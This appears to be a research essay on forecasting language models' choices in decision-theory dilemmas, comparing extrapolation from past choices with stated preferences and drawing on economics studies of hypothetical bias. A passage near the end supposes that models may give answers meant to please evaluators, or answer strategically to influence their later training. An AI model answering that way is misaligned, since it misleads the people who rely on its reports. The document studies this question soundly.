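A human or AI forecaster can also read the record of past choices and predict the new one by judgment. The forecaster can use clues that no formula includes, such as an odd phrase in the prompt. The forecaster still relies on some idea of which cases are alike but doesn't have to write it down, so it is harder to find out why a forecast failed. An AI forecaster that learned decision theory from the same texts as the model may treat the same cases as alike, which would help with textbook dilemmas but perhaps less with unfamiliar ones.

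### Why more Newcomb problems would not help

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict whether the model that took one box and cooperated with its twin will pay after the termite letter. The forecaster considers only CDT, EDT and FDT, starts with equal confidence in each, and assumes that a model departs from its rule in 5% of dilemmas. On the usual verdicts, both of the model's past choices depart from CDT but follow EDT and FDT. The probability of the two choices is therefore 0.05² = 0.0025 under CDT and 0.95² ≈ 0.90 under EDT or FDT. The forecaster's confidence in CDT falls from a third to about 0.1%, and confidence in EDT and FDT rises to just under 50% each. Only EDT recommends paying, so the forecaster should put the chance that the model pays at about 50%.

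Another thousand Newcomb problems and twin dilemmas would not change that figure. EDT and FDT recommend the same choice in each of them, so every new answer changes the probability of both theories by the same factor. FDT recommends paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker and EDT does not, so a single record of the model paying would raise confidence in FDT to about 95%. The forecast that the model will refuse to pay over the termites would then rise to about 90%.

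Newcomb's problem and the hitchhiker together separate all three theories. A forecaster would need at least three two-option dilemmas to separate the six theories that MacDermott and colleagues distinguish, because two dilemmas allow only four patterns of answers.

Predicting a new choice from past ones depends largely on limiting the candidate policies to a short list. Suppose there were only 131 two-option dilemmas in the world and the record covered 130 of them. If the model's policy could be anything, two policies would still fit the record perfectly, one for each answer to the last dilemma. Choice extrapolation gives a forecast only if the forecaster has some reason from outside the record to rule out one of them.

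DTBench has this problem. Its 130 attitude questions separate EDT from CDT, but only a few resemble Parfit's hitchhiker, counterfactual mugging or XOR blackmail, where EDT gives a different answer from FDT and other updateless theories. An expert, Emery Cooper, reviewed the 17 questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not always give EDT's answer. EDT, updateless EDT and FDT all agree on 13 of them. Another was unclear, and one separated EDT from FDT only because it mentioned EDT by name. Ordinary EDT and the updateless theories recommend different answers on the remaining two.

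Those two departures could mean that Opus 4.7 is updateless. But the model also departed from EDT on 13 questions where being updateless makes no difference, and whatever caused those departures could also explain these two. The benchmark's makers tentatively plan to add questions that measure updatelessness separately. They expect it to be harder to separate updateless EDT from FDT, since experts disagree about where the two theories give different answers.

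### How a few choices limit the next one

Economists have long faced a similar problem in using a finite record of a shopper's past purchases to predict what the shopper will buy at new prices. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to make such forecasts without assuming any particular form for the shopper's utility function. He built on Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem about when a set of purchases is consistent with maximising some utility function.

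Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, explain when a shopper's purchases are consistent with some utility function. If she buys bundle A when she could have afforded bundle B, she reveals that she likes A at least as much as B. Such comparisons can form a chain, from A to B to C. Her purchases are consistent unless a chain leads from one bundle to another that she bought when the first was strictly cheaper.

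Two past purchases can be enough to narrow down the next one. Suppose a shopper spent $12 on 2 apples and 8 loaves when apples cost $2 and loaves $1. On another day, when apples cost $1 and loaves $2, she spent $14 on 6 apples and 4 loaves. Now both cost $1 and she has $10 to spend. She can afford either of her old bundles, so she must like whatever she buys at least as much as both. Buying 1 apple and 9 loaves would contradict her first purchase, because she could have bought that bundle for $11 that day but spent $12 on a bundle she likes no better. Buying 7 apples and 3 loaves would contradict her second purchase in the same way. She will therefore buy between 2 and 6 apples, provided that she spends all her money and her tastes have not changed.

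The two purchases cannot narrow this further, but a third might. If she had also spent $23 on 3 apples and 7 loaves when apples cost $3 and loaves $2, the range would shrink to between 3 and 6. Crawford and De Rock note that more observations can only tighten such limits, but that they determine the shopper's preferences completely only when the data densely cover every combination of prices and quantities.

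Similar limits apply to a model's choices when a number, such as the predictor's accuracy, links the dilemmas. Suppose a model takes both boxes when the predictor is 51% accurate and one box at 60%. If greater accuracy never makes it less willing to take one box, it will also take one box at 70%, but its choice at 55% remains open. That kind of assumption can fail, since Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity and not at all at 100%. The termite letter gives a forecaster nothing that plays the role of prices, so past choices don't rule out either paying or refusing.

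### How many choices a theory can accommodate

Past choices that fit a theory are good evidence for it only if other choices would have contradicted it. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, imagine a theorist who designs a questionnaire so that her theory will pass. She picks two-option questions for which some version of the theory fits whatever the subject answers. The size of the largest such questionnaire is the theory's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. Any longer questionnaire has at least one pattern of answers that would refute the theory. A shorter one may too, if its questions are well chosen.

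As a fixed list, CDT, EDT and FDT have a VC dimension of 1. Whichever choice a model makes in Newcomb's problem, at least one of the three fits it. Two dilemmas allow four patterns of answers, and three theories can produce at most three of them. For example, a model that takes both boxes and then pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker fits none of the three theories.

Theories with adjustable parts can fit many more patterns of choices. Basu and Echenique calculate the VC dimension of three theories about how people choose when they don't know which of several possible states the world is in.

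| Theory | How the agent weighs the states | VC dimension, 10 states | VC dimension, 20 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | one probability for each state | 10 | 20 |
| Choquet expected utility | weights on sets of states, which need not add up as probabilities do | at least 252 | at least 184,756 |
| Max-min expected utility | several sets of probabilities, with each option judged by the worst | infinite | infinite |

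The VC dimension of expected utility equals the number of states, so with ten states, any set of 11 questions has at least one pattern of answers that the theory can't fit. For Choquet expected utility, the VC dimension grows exponentially with the number of states. For max-min expected utility, it is 2 with two states but unlimited with three or more, in which case no number of questions guarantees that some answers would contradict the theory. Economists developed these two more flexible theories because many people prefer known odds to unknown ones in a way that is inconsistent with expected utility. These figures assume that the agent values money in proportion to its amount, and would be higher if the theorist could adjust that too.

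None of these theories deals with predictors or copies, but a forecaster can accidentally make FDT flexible in the same way. Applying FDT requires a view about which facts depend on the agent's decision function. If the forecaster settles that question separately for each dilemma, after seeing the model's answer, FDT will fit almost any record of choices and the fit won't help predict the next one. The forecaster therefore has to decide which facts depend on the decision function before seeing the answers.

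### Preferences and mistakes

Even a complete record of an agent's choices would not by itself settle what the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat an agent's policy π as the product of a reward function R, which describes what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions, so that p(R) = π. They prove that for any policy and any reward function there is a planner that connects them, because the planner can ignore the reward and output π.

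A model that always takes one box might want money and plan as FDT recommends. It might want nothing and take one box regardless. Or it might want to be poor but plan so badly that it always does the opposite of what would serve that aim. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer cannot rule out the last two explanations by preferring simpler ones. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the original, and explanations in which the agent wants nothing, or wants exactly whatever it does, are among the simplest of all. The observer therefore needs some assumption about how the agent goes wrong, which cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

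Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about interpreting a policy that the observer already knows in full. Such an observer can predict every choice without knowing what the agent wants. The ambiguity affects forecasts when the record of choices is finite and two explanations of it disagree about a new case. For instance, Grok 4 took one box in the $1,001 version of Newcomb's problem after calculating that taking both was worth more. With more time to think, it would probably take one box again if it follows a rule of always doing so, but it might change its answer if the choice was a mistake.

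Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate preferences and mistakes together. In their games, a language model decides each round how many tokens to contribute or use, alongside a partner whose rule it knows. A low contribution might mean that the model cares little about its partner, looks only one round ahead, or discounts later rounds. Their statistical method allows for each of these, as well as for lapses and a tendency to repeat the last action. They assume that the language model plans well unless its choices support a mistake, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer must bring. Varied games help to test the explanations. For example, shortsightedness cannot explain a low contribution in the last round, because there are no later rounds to consider.

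### When extrapolation works

Basu and Echenique also give the case for relying on past choices. If a theory has a finite VC dimension and the agent really follows some version of it, a forecaster who picks any version that fits the record will forecast accurately once the record is long enough. The number of choices required is roughly proportional to

(VC + ln(1/δ))/ε,

where ε is the error rate the forecaster will tolerate and δ is the chance of doing worse than that. With both set at 5%, the formula gives about 260 for a VC dimension of 10 and about 5,100 for one of 252. For max-min expected utility with three or more states, no number of choices is enough.

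Suppose that a model always follows one of 1,000 rules, and that someone records its choices in 200 dilemmas drawn at random from a large source. A rule that is wrong about more than 5% of the dilemmas in the source has at most a 95% chance of fitting each choice, and so at most a 0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000035 chance of fitting all 200. With 1,000 rules, the chance that any rule this bad fits all 200 choices is at most 3.5%. A forecaster can therefore pick any rule that fits them all and expect it to predict the model's choices in at least 95% of further dilemmas from the same source.

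Under these conditions, confusing EDT with FDT does no harm. If the source contains only Newcomb problems and twin dilemmas, both theories predict every new case correctly. If the theories disagree on 5% of its cases, 200 draws will include about ten of those, and the wrong theory will almost certainly fail to match the model's choices.

But the guarantee covers only the average over cases from the source. A forecaster who is right 95% of the time could be wrong about every case like the hitchhiker, as long as such cases make up no more than 5% of the total. The guarantee does not apply to a dilemma from a different source. A novel dilemma differs in structure from those in the battery, so it is likely either to be rare in the source or to come from outside it.

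Abels and colleagues found that how well past choices predict new ones can depend heavily on where the past choices come from. They gave three models fifteen preference tests, ten established and five new, in which the model picks from menus of payoffs for itself, another player and the environment. The same models also played three games about shared resources and collective risks. The models gave roughly equal weight to their own payoff and the other player's in the menus, but almost all the weight to their own in the games. When the researchers used the menu choices to forecast the last round of each game, they underestimated how much every model would earn for itself in every game.

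Forecasts from one game to another kept some predictive value and did better than forecasts from one-off menus to games with a partner. A forecaster who had seen only the menus could not have known that the difference between menus and games would matter. Written verdicts on Newcomb-like problems may predict an AI agent's actual decisions only about as well as the menu choices predicted choices in the games.

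### Policies made of separate habits

The guarantee also fails if the model follows no general rule. It might have one habit for Newcomb's problem, another for prisoner's dilemmas and another for blackmail, with nothing uniting them. If there are m kinds of dilemma and a separate habit for each, any set of answers to a questionnaire with one dilemma of each kind fits this description, so its VC dimension is m. One recorded choice of each kind is then enough to predict the model's other choices within those kinds, but no record of past choices helps predict what it will do in a new kind of dilemma.

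*Alignment Revisited* (2025), which compares the principles models state with those their choices seem to follow, reports that even minor changes of context could substantially alter a model's expressed preferences. One of Opus 4.7's 13 unexplained departures from EDT may be another example. According to Cooper, that question has the structure of a smoking lesion problem in which both FDT and EDT with the tickle defence recommend the equivalent of smoking, but Opus chose the equivalent of abstaining. Models in an informal test of the original problem chose to smoke. That test did not include Opus 4.7, but the contrast suggests that changing the story might be enough to change a model's choice.

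*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* gives evidence both for and against relying on past choices to predict new ones. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on 32 versions of a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. They scored each answer against others from the same batch, which favours defection. Afterwards, Kimi said 18 times out of 20 that it is irrational to cooperate in such a dilemma. Asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in it, Kimi said no all 20 times, although LessWrong users mostly recommend cooperation, so either answer would have been a poor basis for predicting the other.

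Yet the training also changed Kimi's answers to questions that were not about twins. On DTBench, 24 attitude answers moved from EDT's side to CDT's and only 2 moved the other way. Kimi also became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. This suggests that Kimi's answers are connected, since training on one kind of dilemma should otherwise have left its answers to other kinds unchanged. But about two thirds of the answers that had favoured EDT still favoured it after training, so the connection is loose.

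The best evidence against a pure patchwork comes from more ordinary decisions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden enemy in games of Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case they put 16 different questions, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then tried to predict a model's answers to some of the questions from its answers to the rest, using a single number for each case, the model's inferred degree of belief z. For decisions with a stated threshold τ, such as "act if the probability is above 33%", their formula was

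logit Pr(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), and α and β are the same for every wording. The model becomes more likely to act as its belief rises past the threshold.

The formula predicted the choices of the most capable models well. It remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted it on two of the areas and tested it on the third, even when the wording of the decision was also new. It was much less accurate for less capable models, so a forecaster has more reason to expect a general rule behind a strong model's choices than behind a weak model's.

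However, in all of these decisions, the right action depends on a fact that the action gives no evidence about. A model could choose consistently in them and still have separate habits for dealing with predictors and copies. DeepSeek and Gemma come close to being an example, since their choices fitted one formula with two players but not with three.

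## How accurate are people's stated preferences as forecasts of their choices?

When a dilemma is unlike anything in the record, a forecaster can still ask the model what it would do. Economists have asked people this kind of question for decades and have often compared their answers with what they later did.

A stated preference is what someone says they prefer or would choose when nothing depends on the answer. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from choices that had consequences. Hypothetical bias is the systematic difference between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice has consequences. A model's verdicts on written dilemmas are stated preferences, so the economists' results bear most directly on whether those verdicts predict real decisions. The results are weaker evidence about stated rules, because economists usually ask people about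 particular options rather than the principle they follow.

### Why economists ask, and how

After the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, economists could estimate some of the damage from past behaviour. One estimate put the lost recreation at about $4 million. But many Americans who cared about the coast would never have visited it, and nothing they had bought showed how much they cared. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson, 2012) describes a survey that Carson and his colleagues ran for the state of Alaska, which estimated that the American public would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill.

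In this method, called contingent valuation, a survey describes a problem, a government plan to deal with it, and a tax or utility bill that everyone would have to pay if the plan went ahead. Researchers assign each respondent a cost at random and ask whether they would support the plan at that cost. The share who agree at each cost shows roughly how much people would pay. Good surveys are long. The one on the Exxon Valdez had 39 pages of questions and explanations and 14 pages of maps and photographs.

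For a product with several features, researchers more often use a discrete choice experiment. Respondents usually make about ten choices, each among a few imaginary versions of the product, and can often decline them all. The researchers vary the features separately, which seldom happens in real markets.

A random-utility model turns the answers into a forecast. It treats the utility of option i as Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ, where Vᵢ adds up the values of the option's known features and εᵢ covers everything the researcher can't see. On the usual assumption about how ε varies, the probability that someone picks option i is

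Pr(i) = exp(μVᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(μVⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the options and μ is a scale factor. The larger μ is, the more reliably people pick the option with the highest V.

Suppose people's answers imply that a flu jab at the local pharmacy is worth 1.5 units to them, that each dollar of its price lowers that value by 0.05, and that going without is worth zero. With μ = 1, a $10 jab has V = 1, and the model forecasts that 73% of people will get it. At $50, V = −1 and the forecast is 27%. The model can make these forecasts even if no pharmacy has ever charged either price.

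### Predicting who will take a product

Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018), in *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, searched for studies that had checked such forecasts against real health decisions. They found eight among more than 6,000 search results, and six of those had enough data to combine. The decisions included vaccinating a newborn in the Netherlands, treating latent tuberculosis in Canada, and screening for chlamydia in Britain.

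Pooled sensitivity was 88%, meaning that the experiments correctly identified 88% of the people who took the product. Specificity, the share of refusers correctly identified, was only 34%. The area under the curve was 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 means that the forecast ranks every taker above every refuser.

Across the six studies, the experiments correctly predicted 636 of 844 decisions, or 75%. Ignoring the surveys and predicting that everyone would take the product would have been correct 638 times, two more than the experiments.

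In an update, *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues (2025) pooled ten studies and got better results. Sensitivity was 89%, specificity 52% and the area under the curve 0.81. But results varied widely between studies, and the plausible range for specificity runs from 32% to 72%. Experiments were better at identifying refusers if they took place in clinical settings or used statistical models that allowed for differences in people's tastes.

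Whether figures like these amount to a useful forecast depends on the base rate, the share of people who take the product. If that share is u, then

accuracy = sensitivity × u + specificity × (1 − u).

| Share who take the product | Accuracy with the 2018 figures | Accuracy with the 2025 figures | Accuracy of the better blanket guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 59% | 80% (nobody takes it) |
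| 50% | 61% | 71% | 50% |
| 80% | 77% | 82% | 80% (everybody takes it) |

With the 2018 figures, the experiment's predictions are more accurate than guessing that everyone takes the product or that no one does only when between 43% and 74% of people take it. With the 2025 figures, that range widens to 35% to 83%.

The base rate also affects which predictions are more reliable. Quaife and colleagues conclude that a prediction that someone will take a product is more reliable than a prediction that they won't. That was true in most of their studies, where at least three-quarters of people said yes. But if half the people took the product, a predicted yes would be right 57% of the time and a predicted no 74%, given the same sensitivity and specificity.

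A blanket guess has a large advantage in these comparisons because it is easy to pick the right one afterwards. In a British study of health checks at pharmacies, only 34 of 128 people had the check. The experiment's predictions were right for 52% of the 128, while a guess that everybody would have the check would have been right for 27%. For a new product, nobody knows in advance which blanket guess to make.

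A forecaster with a record of a model's choices can predict new ones better than a forecaster without it. If the model has given EDT's answer to 90% of earlier questions, the forecaster can simply predict that it will give EDT's answer again, and a stated rule that predicts 88% of new answers correctly may add nothing.

The best single result comes from *Can healthcare choice be predicted using stated preference data?* (de Bekker-Grob, Donkers and colleagues, 2020), which correctly predicted 91% of 377 people's decisions about flu vaccination. Its models allowed for differences in people's tastes and in how consistently they choose. Forty-nine people acted differently from what they had said. Interviews with some of them suggested that the survey had left out influences such as practical barriers and the attitudes of those around them.

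### Predicting how much people will pay

People's forecasts are less accurate when they state an amount of money. List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, combined 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about three. Kanya, Saghera and colleagues (2019), in *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, reviewed 159 comparisons and found a similar average ratio of stated to actual amounts, 3.2, with individual ratios from 0.7 to 11.8. When they statistically pooled the ratios of average amounts, they got a lower figure of 1.79.

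Other reviews give lower figures still. Carson cites one in which the median ratio was 1.35 and a few huge outliers raised the average. For consumer goods, *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* puts the average overstatement at 21%. It also reports that indirect methods, which infer an amount from other answers, overstate more than asking people directly what they would pay, contrary to what most researchers expected.

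Carson points out that people overstate how likely they are to buy a new product but understate how likely they are to buy one already on the market. He thinks both errors make sense as strategy, because showing enthusiasm for a new product encourages a company to launch it, and showing reluctance about an existing one encourages the company to cut the price.

The "real" choices in these comparisons often come from experiments too. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, sorted tests of choice experiments by how realistic those choices were. In 39 tests, the choices came from another experiment with at least some real stakes. Only seven tests used choices that people made in ordinary life without knowing they were being observed.

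### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to divide stated amounts by a correction factor. Using the factors from the reviews above, a stated $90 becomes anything from $28 to $74, depending on which review the researcher trusts. The right factor also varies with the product. Dividing everyone's answer by the same number leaves their order unchanged, so it can correct a forecast of total spending without improving a forecast of who will pay more than whom.

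Another remedy is to ask people how sure they are and count only the confident ones as buyers. *External Validity of Contingent Valuation* notes that, in many kinds of experiment, more people say yes when the choice is hypothetical than when it is real, and that adjusting for certainty narrows the gap. Setting the confidence cut-off is difficult because researchers need data on some real choices to do it.

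To make stated preferences more accurate, researchers have warned respondents that people tend to exaggerate, asked them to swear to answer honestly, reminded them of their budget or given them time to think. Haghani and colleagues judge these methods effective overall, though unevenly so, and recommend that every choice experiment use at least one.

The remedy with the most theory behind it is to make people's answers affect what happens. Carson and Theodore Groves argue that a yes-or-no question gives people the same reason to answer truthfully as a binding ballot, provided they think the survey may influence the government and that they would have to pay if the plan went ahead. Poe and Vossler (2012), in *Consequentiality and contingent values*, call this an emerging paradigm for understanding hypothetical bias.

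Ballot results provide some evidence that stated preferences predict choices. In the few American cases where a survey had nearly the same wording as a ballot proposition, Carson reports that the survey came close to the result, and that it understated support when researchers counted "don't know" as "no". He also cites 616 comparisons between contingent valuation surveys and estimates from behaviour, such as how far people travel to go fishing. On average, the survey value was 0.89 times the behavioural one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because estimates from travel also depend on a model. Carson also acknowledges that published ratios cluster either near one or very high, which suggests that some researchers on both sides published what they expected to find.

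### Combining statements with choices

A forecaster can also fit one model to statements and real choices together, instead of correcting the statements. Ben-Akiva and Morikawa worked on this approach in 1990, and Adamowicz, Louviere and Williams used it in 1994 to value natural sites. The idea is that both kinds of data reflect the same tastes but with different amounts of noise, so the joint model gives each feature the same value in both and lets the scale factor μ differ.

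Suppose real choices have a scale of 1 and survey answers a scale of 0.6. People then choose an option that is better by one unit 73% of the time in real life and 65% of the time in the survey. The percentages differ only because the survey answers are noisier, but a forecaster who saw only the percentages might conclude that people's tastes had changed.

Joint estimation is useful because survey answers can separate motives that choices alone may not, and a model's stated rule might be useful for much the same reason. Bigger cars usually cost more, so purchases alone may not show how much buyers care about size and how much about price, but a survey can include a big, cheap car. Likewise, a model's choices in Newcomb's problem and the twin dilemma can't separate EDT from FDT, but its answer to a question about the hitchhiker might.

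Pooling survey and purchase data fails if the two reflect different tastes. *Pooling stated and revealed preference data in the presence of RP endogeneity* (Helveston, Feit and Michalek, 2018) tests when pooling helps by simulating shoppers whose true tastes are known. Real purchases can mislead because of features the researcher has not recorded. For example, stylish cars may cost more, which makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. If the survey is wrong in the same direction, the data pass the standard statistical test for pooling, and the joint estimate is wrong too. Survey data can also be so plentiful that they dominate the result.

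A few studies have tested incremental validity, meaning whether adding people's statements improves forecasts, on choices they had set aside. In *Modeling Recreation Site Choice*, Haener, Boxall and Adamowicz (2000) tried to predict which of 11 zones 157 moose hunters in Saskatchewan had visited on 336 trips. They had records of trips by other hunters in the same area, a postal survey of Saskatchewan hunters, and an in-person survey of hunters in Alberta.

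| Data behind the forecast | Trips placed in the wrong zone, out of 336 | Correlation with individual hunters' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Other hunters' real trips | 57 | 0.52 |
| Postal survey | 96 | 0.35 |
| In-person survey | 53 | 0.52 |
| Real trips and postal survey | 94 | 0.35 |
| Real trips and in-person survey | 51 | 0.51 |

Adding the good survey to the data on real trips made the forecast place six more trips in the right zone, but it did not improve forecasts for individual hunters. Adding the poor survey made the joint forecast much worse, hardly better than a forecast from the poor survey alone. Haener and colleagues think the in-person survey did better because the hunters could ask questions and gave more thought to their answers. That seems likely, although the surveys also differed in other ways.

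Two studies of shopping are more encouraging. *Enriching Scanner Panel Models with Choice Experiments* combined supermarket records of detergent purchases with a choice experiment. A model fitted to both predicted held-out purchases significantly better than one fitted only to the records. *Observed and Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity in Brand-Choice Models* used purchases and stated brand preferences from the same people, which is closer to having a language model's past choices and its own stated decision theory. Including the stated preferences significantly improved prediction. Leaving them out overestimated shoppers' loyalty to brands and sensitivity to prices.

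General attitudes seem to improve forecasts less. Verhoef and Franses (2002), in *On combining revealed and stated preferences to forecast customer behavior*, used a Dutch financial company's records on about 2,000 customers and survey answers about their satisfaction, their commitment and whether they recommended the company. They fitted models to about two-thirds of the customers and predicted what the rest would do. When predicting whether customers stayed, the model using only the records gave an average probability of 83.1% to what each customer did. Adding the survey raised this to 83.6%, while the model using only the survey gave 80.7%. Adding the survey made almost no difference to predictions of how many extra services customers bought or of the company's share of their business.

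All these tests concerned familiar options. The hunters chose among zones that other hunters had already visited, and the bank's customers mostly carried on as before. Extrapolating from past choices works best under these conditions. Stated preferences could improve forecasts more for a product nobody has bought, but there would be no purchases of that product to combine them with.

### Are the answers about anything?

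Hausman (2012) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Contingent Valuation*, published in the same journal issue as Carson's article, and calls the method hopeless. He thinks people answering these surveys often have no stable preferences and make up their answers on the spot, in which case no correction factor will help.

His evidence includes hypothetical bias and the large gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up. But he puts most weight on insensitivity to scope, meaning that people sometimes state much the same value for very different amounts of a good. In one survey, shoppers said they would pay about the same to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from oil.

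Carson replies that it was reasonable for shoppers to treat these numbers alike, because the survey also described them as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. When another researcher repeated the survey with 1% and 10%, people offered clearly more for the larger number. Carson had also found 30 tests in which people responded to scope. He notes that students failed the stricter requirement that the values of the parts add up to the value of the whole, even when the goods were real pizza and coffee.

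Haab, Interis and colleagues also defend the method against Hausman in *From Hopeless to Curious?* (2013), though they say the debate is still open. Both sides had ties to the Exxon Valdez case. Carson worked on it for the government, and Hausman edited the volume of research that Exxon had sponsored for it.

Carson has the stronger argument on scope, because some surveys pass the test, which shows that failing it isn't inevitable. But an accurate forecast takes more than sensitivity to scope, since someone could say they would pay twice as much for twice as many birds and then pay neither amount.

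### Which causes carry over to language models

Language models' stated preferences also differ from those their choices reveal, and some of the causes are probably the same as in people. Hausman's complaint is the clearest example, because a model may well be composing its decision theory as it answers. Kimi K2.6's stated theory varied from sample to sample, and Claude Fable 5's choice in Newcomb's problem reportedly depends on the prompt.

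Simplified descriptions are another likely cause. Quaife and colleagues point out that a choice task always leaves out things that matter in real life. A model reading a written dilemma learns that the predictor is accurate and that there are exactly two options, but an AI agent in the middle of a long task might have to notice for itself that it is dealing with a copy. In the work by Abels and colleagues, preference menus predicted models' behaviour in games poorly, which suggests that a change of format can matter even if neither format has real stakes.

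People also give answers that make them look good. Training models partly on people's ratings of their answers could have a similar effect. Mythos 5 wrote that the expected answer to a blackmail problem was no, which is how a respondent trying to please an interviewer might reason. To answer strategically in the way Carson describes, a model would also have to expect its answer to change something, such as its later training, and care about the result.

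A person who agrees to pay $50 in a survey may have forgotten about the rent, but a model has no expenses, so reminding it of its budget would be pointless. This also makes it harder to apply the best remedy, which is to carry out the choice. Experimenters can do that for a model, but it is unclear what would make the outcome matter to it as $50 matters to a person.

The delay between stating a preference and making the choice should matter much less for a language model than for a person. People resolve to quit smoking next month and then smoke when the day comes. A model with fixed weights doesn't change over time, though its developer may replace it before the choice is made.

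Researchers can also avoid two measurement problems by studying language models instead of people. One is that people drop out. In two of the studies that Quaife and colleagues pooled, researchers could compare predictions with real choices for only about a quarter of the respondents, and those people may have been unusual. The other is that people may remember their first answer when they make the real choice. With a model, researchers can prevent this by putting the question and the choice to the same weights in separate conversations.

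## When have people's evaluations forecast better than extrapolation from their choices?

Surveys added little to the records of moose hunters' past trips, but past choices are much less informative when the thing about to change has never changed before. Bernheim, Bjorkegren and colleagues recreated that problem in a laboratory in *Non-Choice Evaluations Predict Behavioral Responses to Changes in Economic Conditions* (2013, revised 2015). They recorded which snacks people bought at two prices, then tried to forecast the purchases at one price using only those at the other. Purchases at a single price gave them no direct evidence of how people respond to price.

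In this experiment, people's reports forecast better than extrapolation from their choices, but only after the researchers had used real choices to work out what the reports meant.

### The snack experiment

The 365 participants came to a Stanford laboratory in mid-afternoon, when people tend to be hungry. Each spent about half an hour at a computer answering questions about 189 snacks, including candy, crackers, cereal and soup. They then waited another half hour, during which they could eat only a snack they had bought in the experiment.

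Thirty people made real choices about whether to buy each snack at $0.25 and at $0.75. Each person made 378 decisions and knew that the experimenters would pick one at random and carry it out. Because any one decision was unlikely to count, people might have treated them all as hypothetical. To check, the researchers gave another 35 people five clearly marked real decisions among many hypothetical ones. In those real decisions, the second group bought only 1.6 percentage points more often than the first group did for the same snacks, a difference well within chance.

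Other groups, mostly of 28 people, gave reports instead. Nobody in the main groups both gave reports and made choices, so one task couldn't influence the other.

| Kind of report | What people answered |
|---|---|
| Standard hypothetical choice | whether they would buy the snack at this price |
| Hypothetical choice with a script | the same, after a text urging them to take the question seriously |
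| Likelihood | how likely they would be to buy it, on a five-point scale |
| Peer's choice | how a typical undergraduate of their own gender would answer the likelihood question |
| Willingness to pay | how much they would pay for it |
| Ratings | for example, how happy the purchase would make them, how tempting or healthy the snack is, whether they would regret it, and what others would think |

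In the real-choice group, people bought the average snack 27.8% of the time at $0.25 and 20.3% of the time at $0.75. A forecaster who had seen only the purchases at $0.75 had to predict a rise of 7.5 percentage points when the price fell to $0.25.

### Two forecasts that did worse than predicting no change

When prices don't vary, economists often use a structural model, which relies on a theory to relate price to something that did vary, in this case serving size. If a snack's value is proportional to its weight, a smaller serving at the same price resembles a higher price for the same serving. Bernheim and colleagues fitted several models on this assumption, and even the most accurate predicted a rise of 19 points, over two and a half times the actual rise.

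Forecasting from what people said they would buy also worked badly. About 38% said they would buy the average snack at $0.25 and 23% at $0.75. They overstated how much they would buy, as people usually do in hypothetical choices. They also overstated the effect of price, since their answers implied that the lower price would raise purchases by 14.9 percentage points, twice the actual increase.

For individual snacks, both methods had larger typical errors than a forecast of no change in purchases. But the structural model is a weak example of extrapolation because it relied only on serving sizes, and Bernheim and colleagues say its failure does not discredit structural models in general.

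### Calibrating reports against choices

For their own method, the researchers collected reports about every snack at both prices. They estimated how purchases relate to reports across the 189 snacks, using only real purchases at $0.75, and then applied that relation to the reports about $0.25.

The simplest version uses only the standard hypothetical question. At $0.75, if 10 percentage points more people said they would buy one snack than another, about 4.7 points more really bought it. When the price fell to $0.25, the share who said they would buy rose by 14.9 points. The forecast rise in real purchases is therefore

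0.466 × 14.9 ≈ 6.9 points,

which the researchers add to the real purchase rate at $0.75. People exaggerated the effect of a lower price by about as much as they exaggerated the differences between snacks, so a correction learned from the snacks also worked for the price.

A model that used both the standard question and the one about a peer did better still, predicting a rise of 7.66 points. Bernheim and colleagues preferred this model based on criteria that did not involve purchases at the new price. They also ran the exercise in reverse, predicting purchases at $0.75 from those at $0.25. In the table, typical error is the root-mean-square error across snacks, in percentage points.

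| Forecast | Rise from $0.75 to $0.25 (real: 7.5) | Typical error | Fall from $0.25 to $0.75 (real: 7.5) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.7 |
| Structural model | 19.1 | 15.5 | 21.8 | 16.8 |
| Stated purchase rate, taken literally | 18.1 | 15.6 | 4.3 | 10.2 |
| Stated change, added to real purchases | 14.9 | 11.7 | 14.9 | 11.7 |
| One calibrated question | 7.0 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
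| Two calibrated questions | 7.7 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 5.6 |
| All reports, calibrated | 6.4 | 5.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Other snacks' real price responses | 7.5 | 6.1 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Other snacks' real price responses and all reports | 7.6 | 5.4 | 7.5 | 4.7 |

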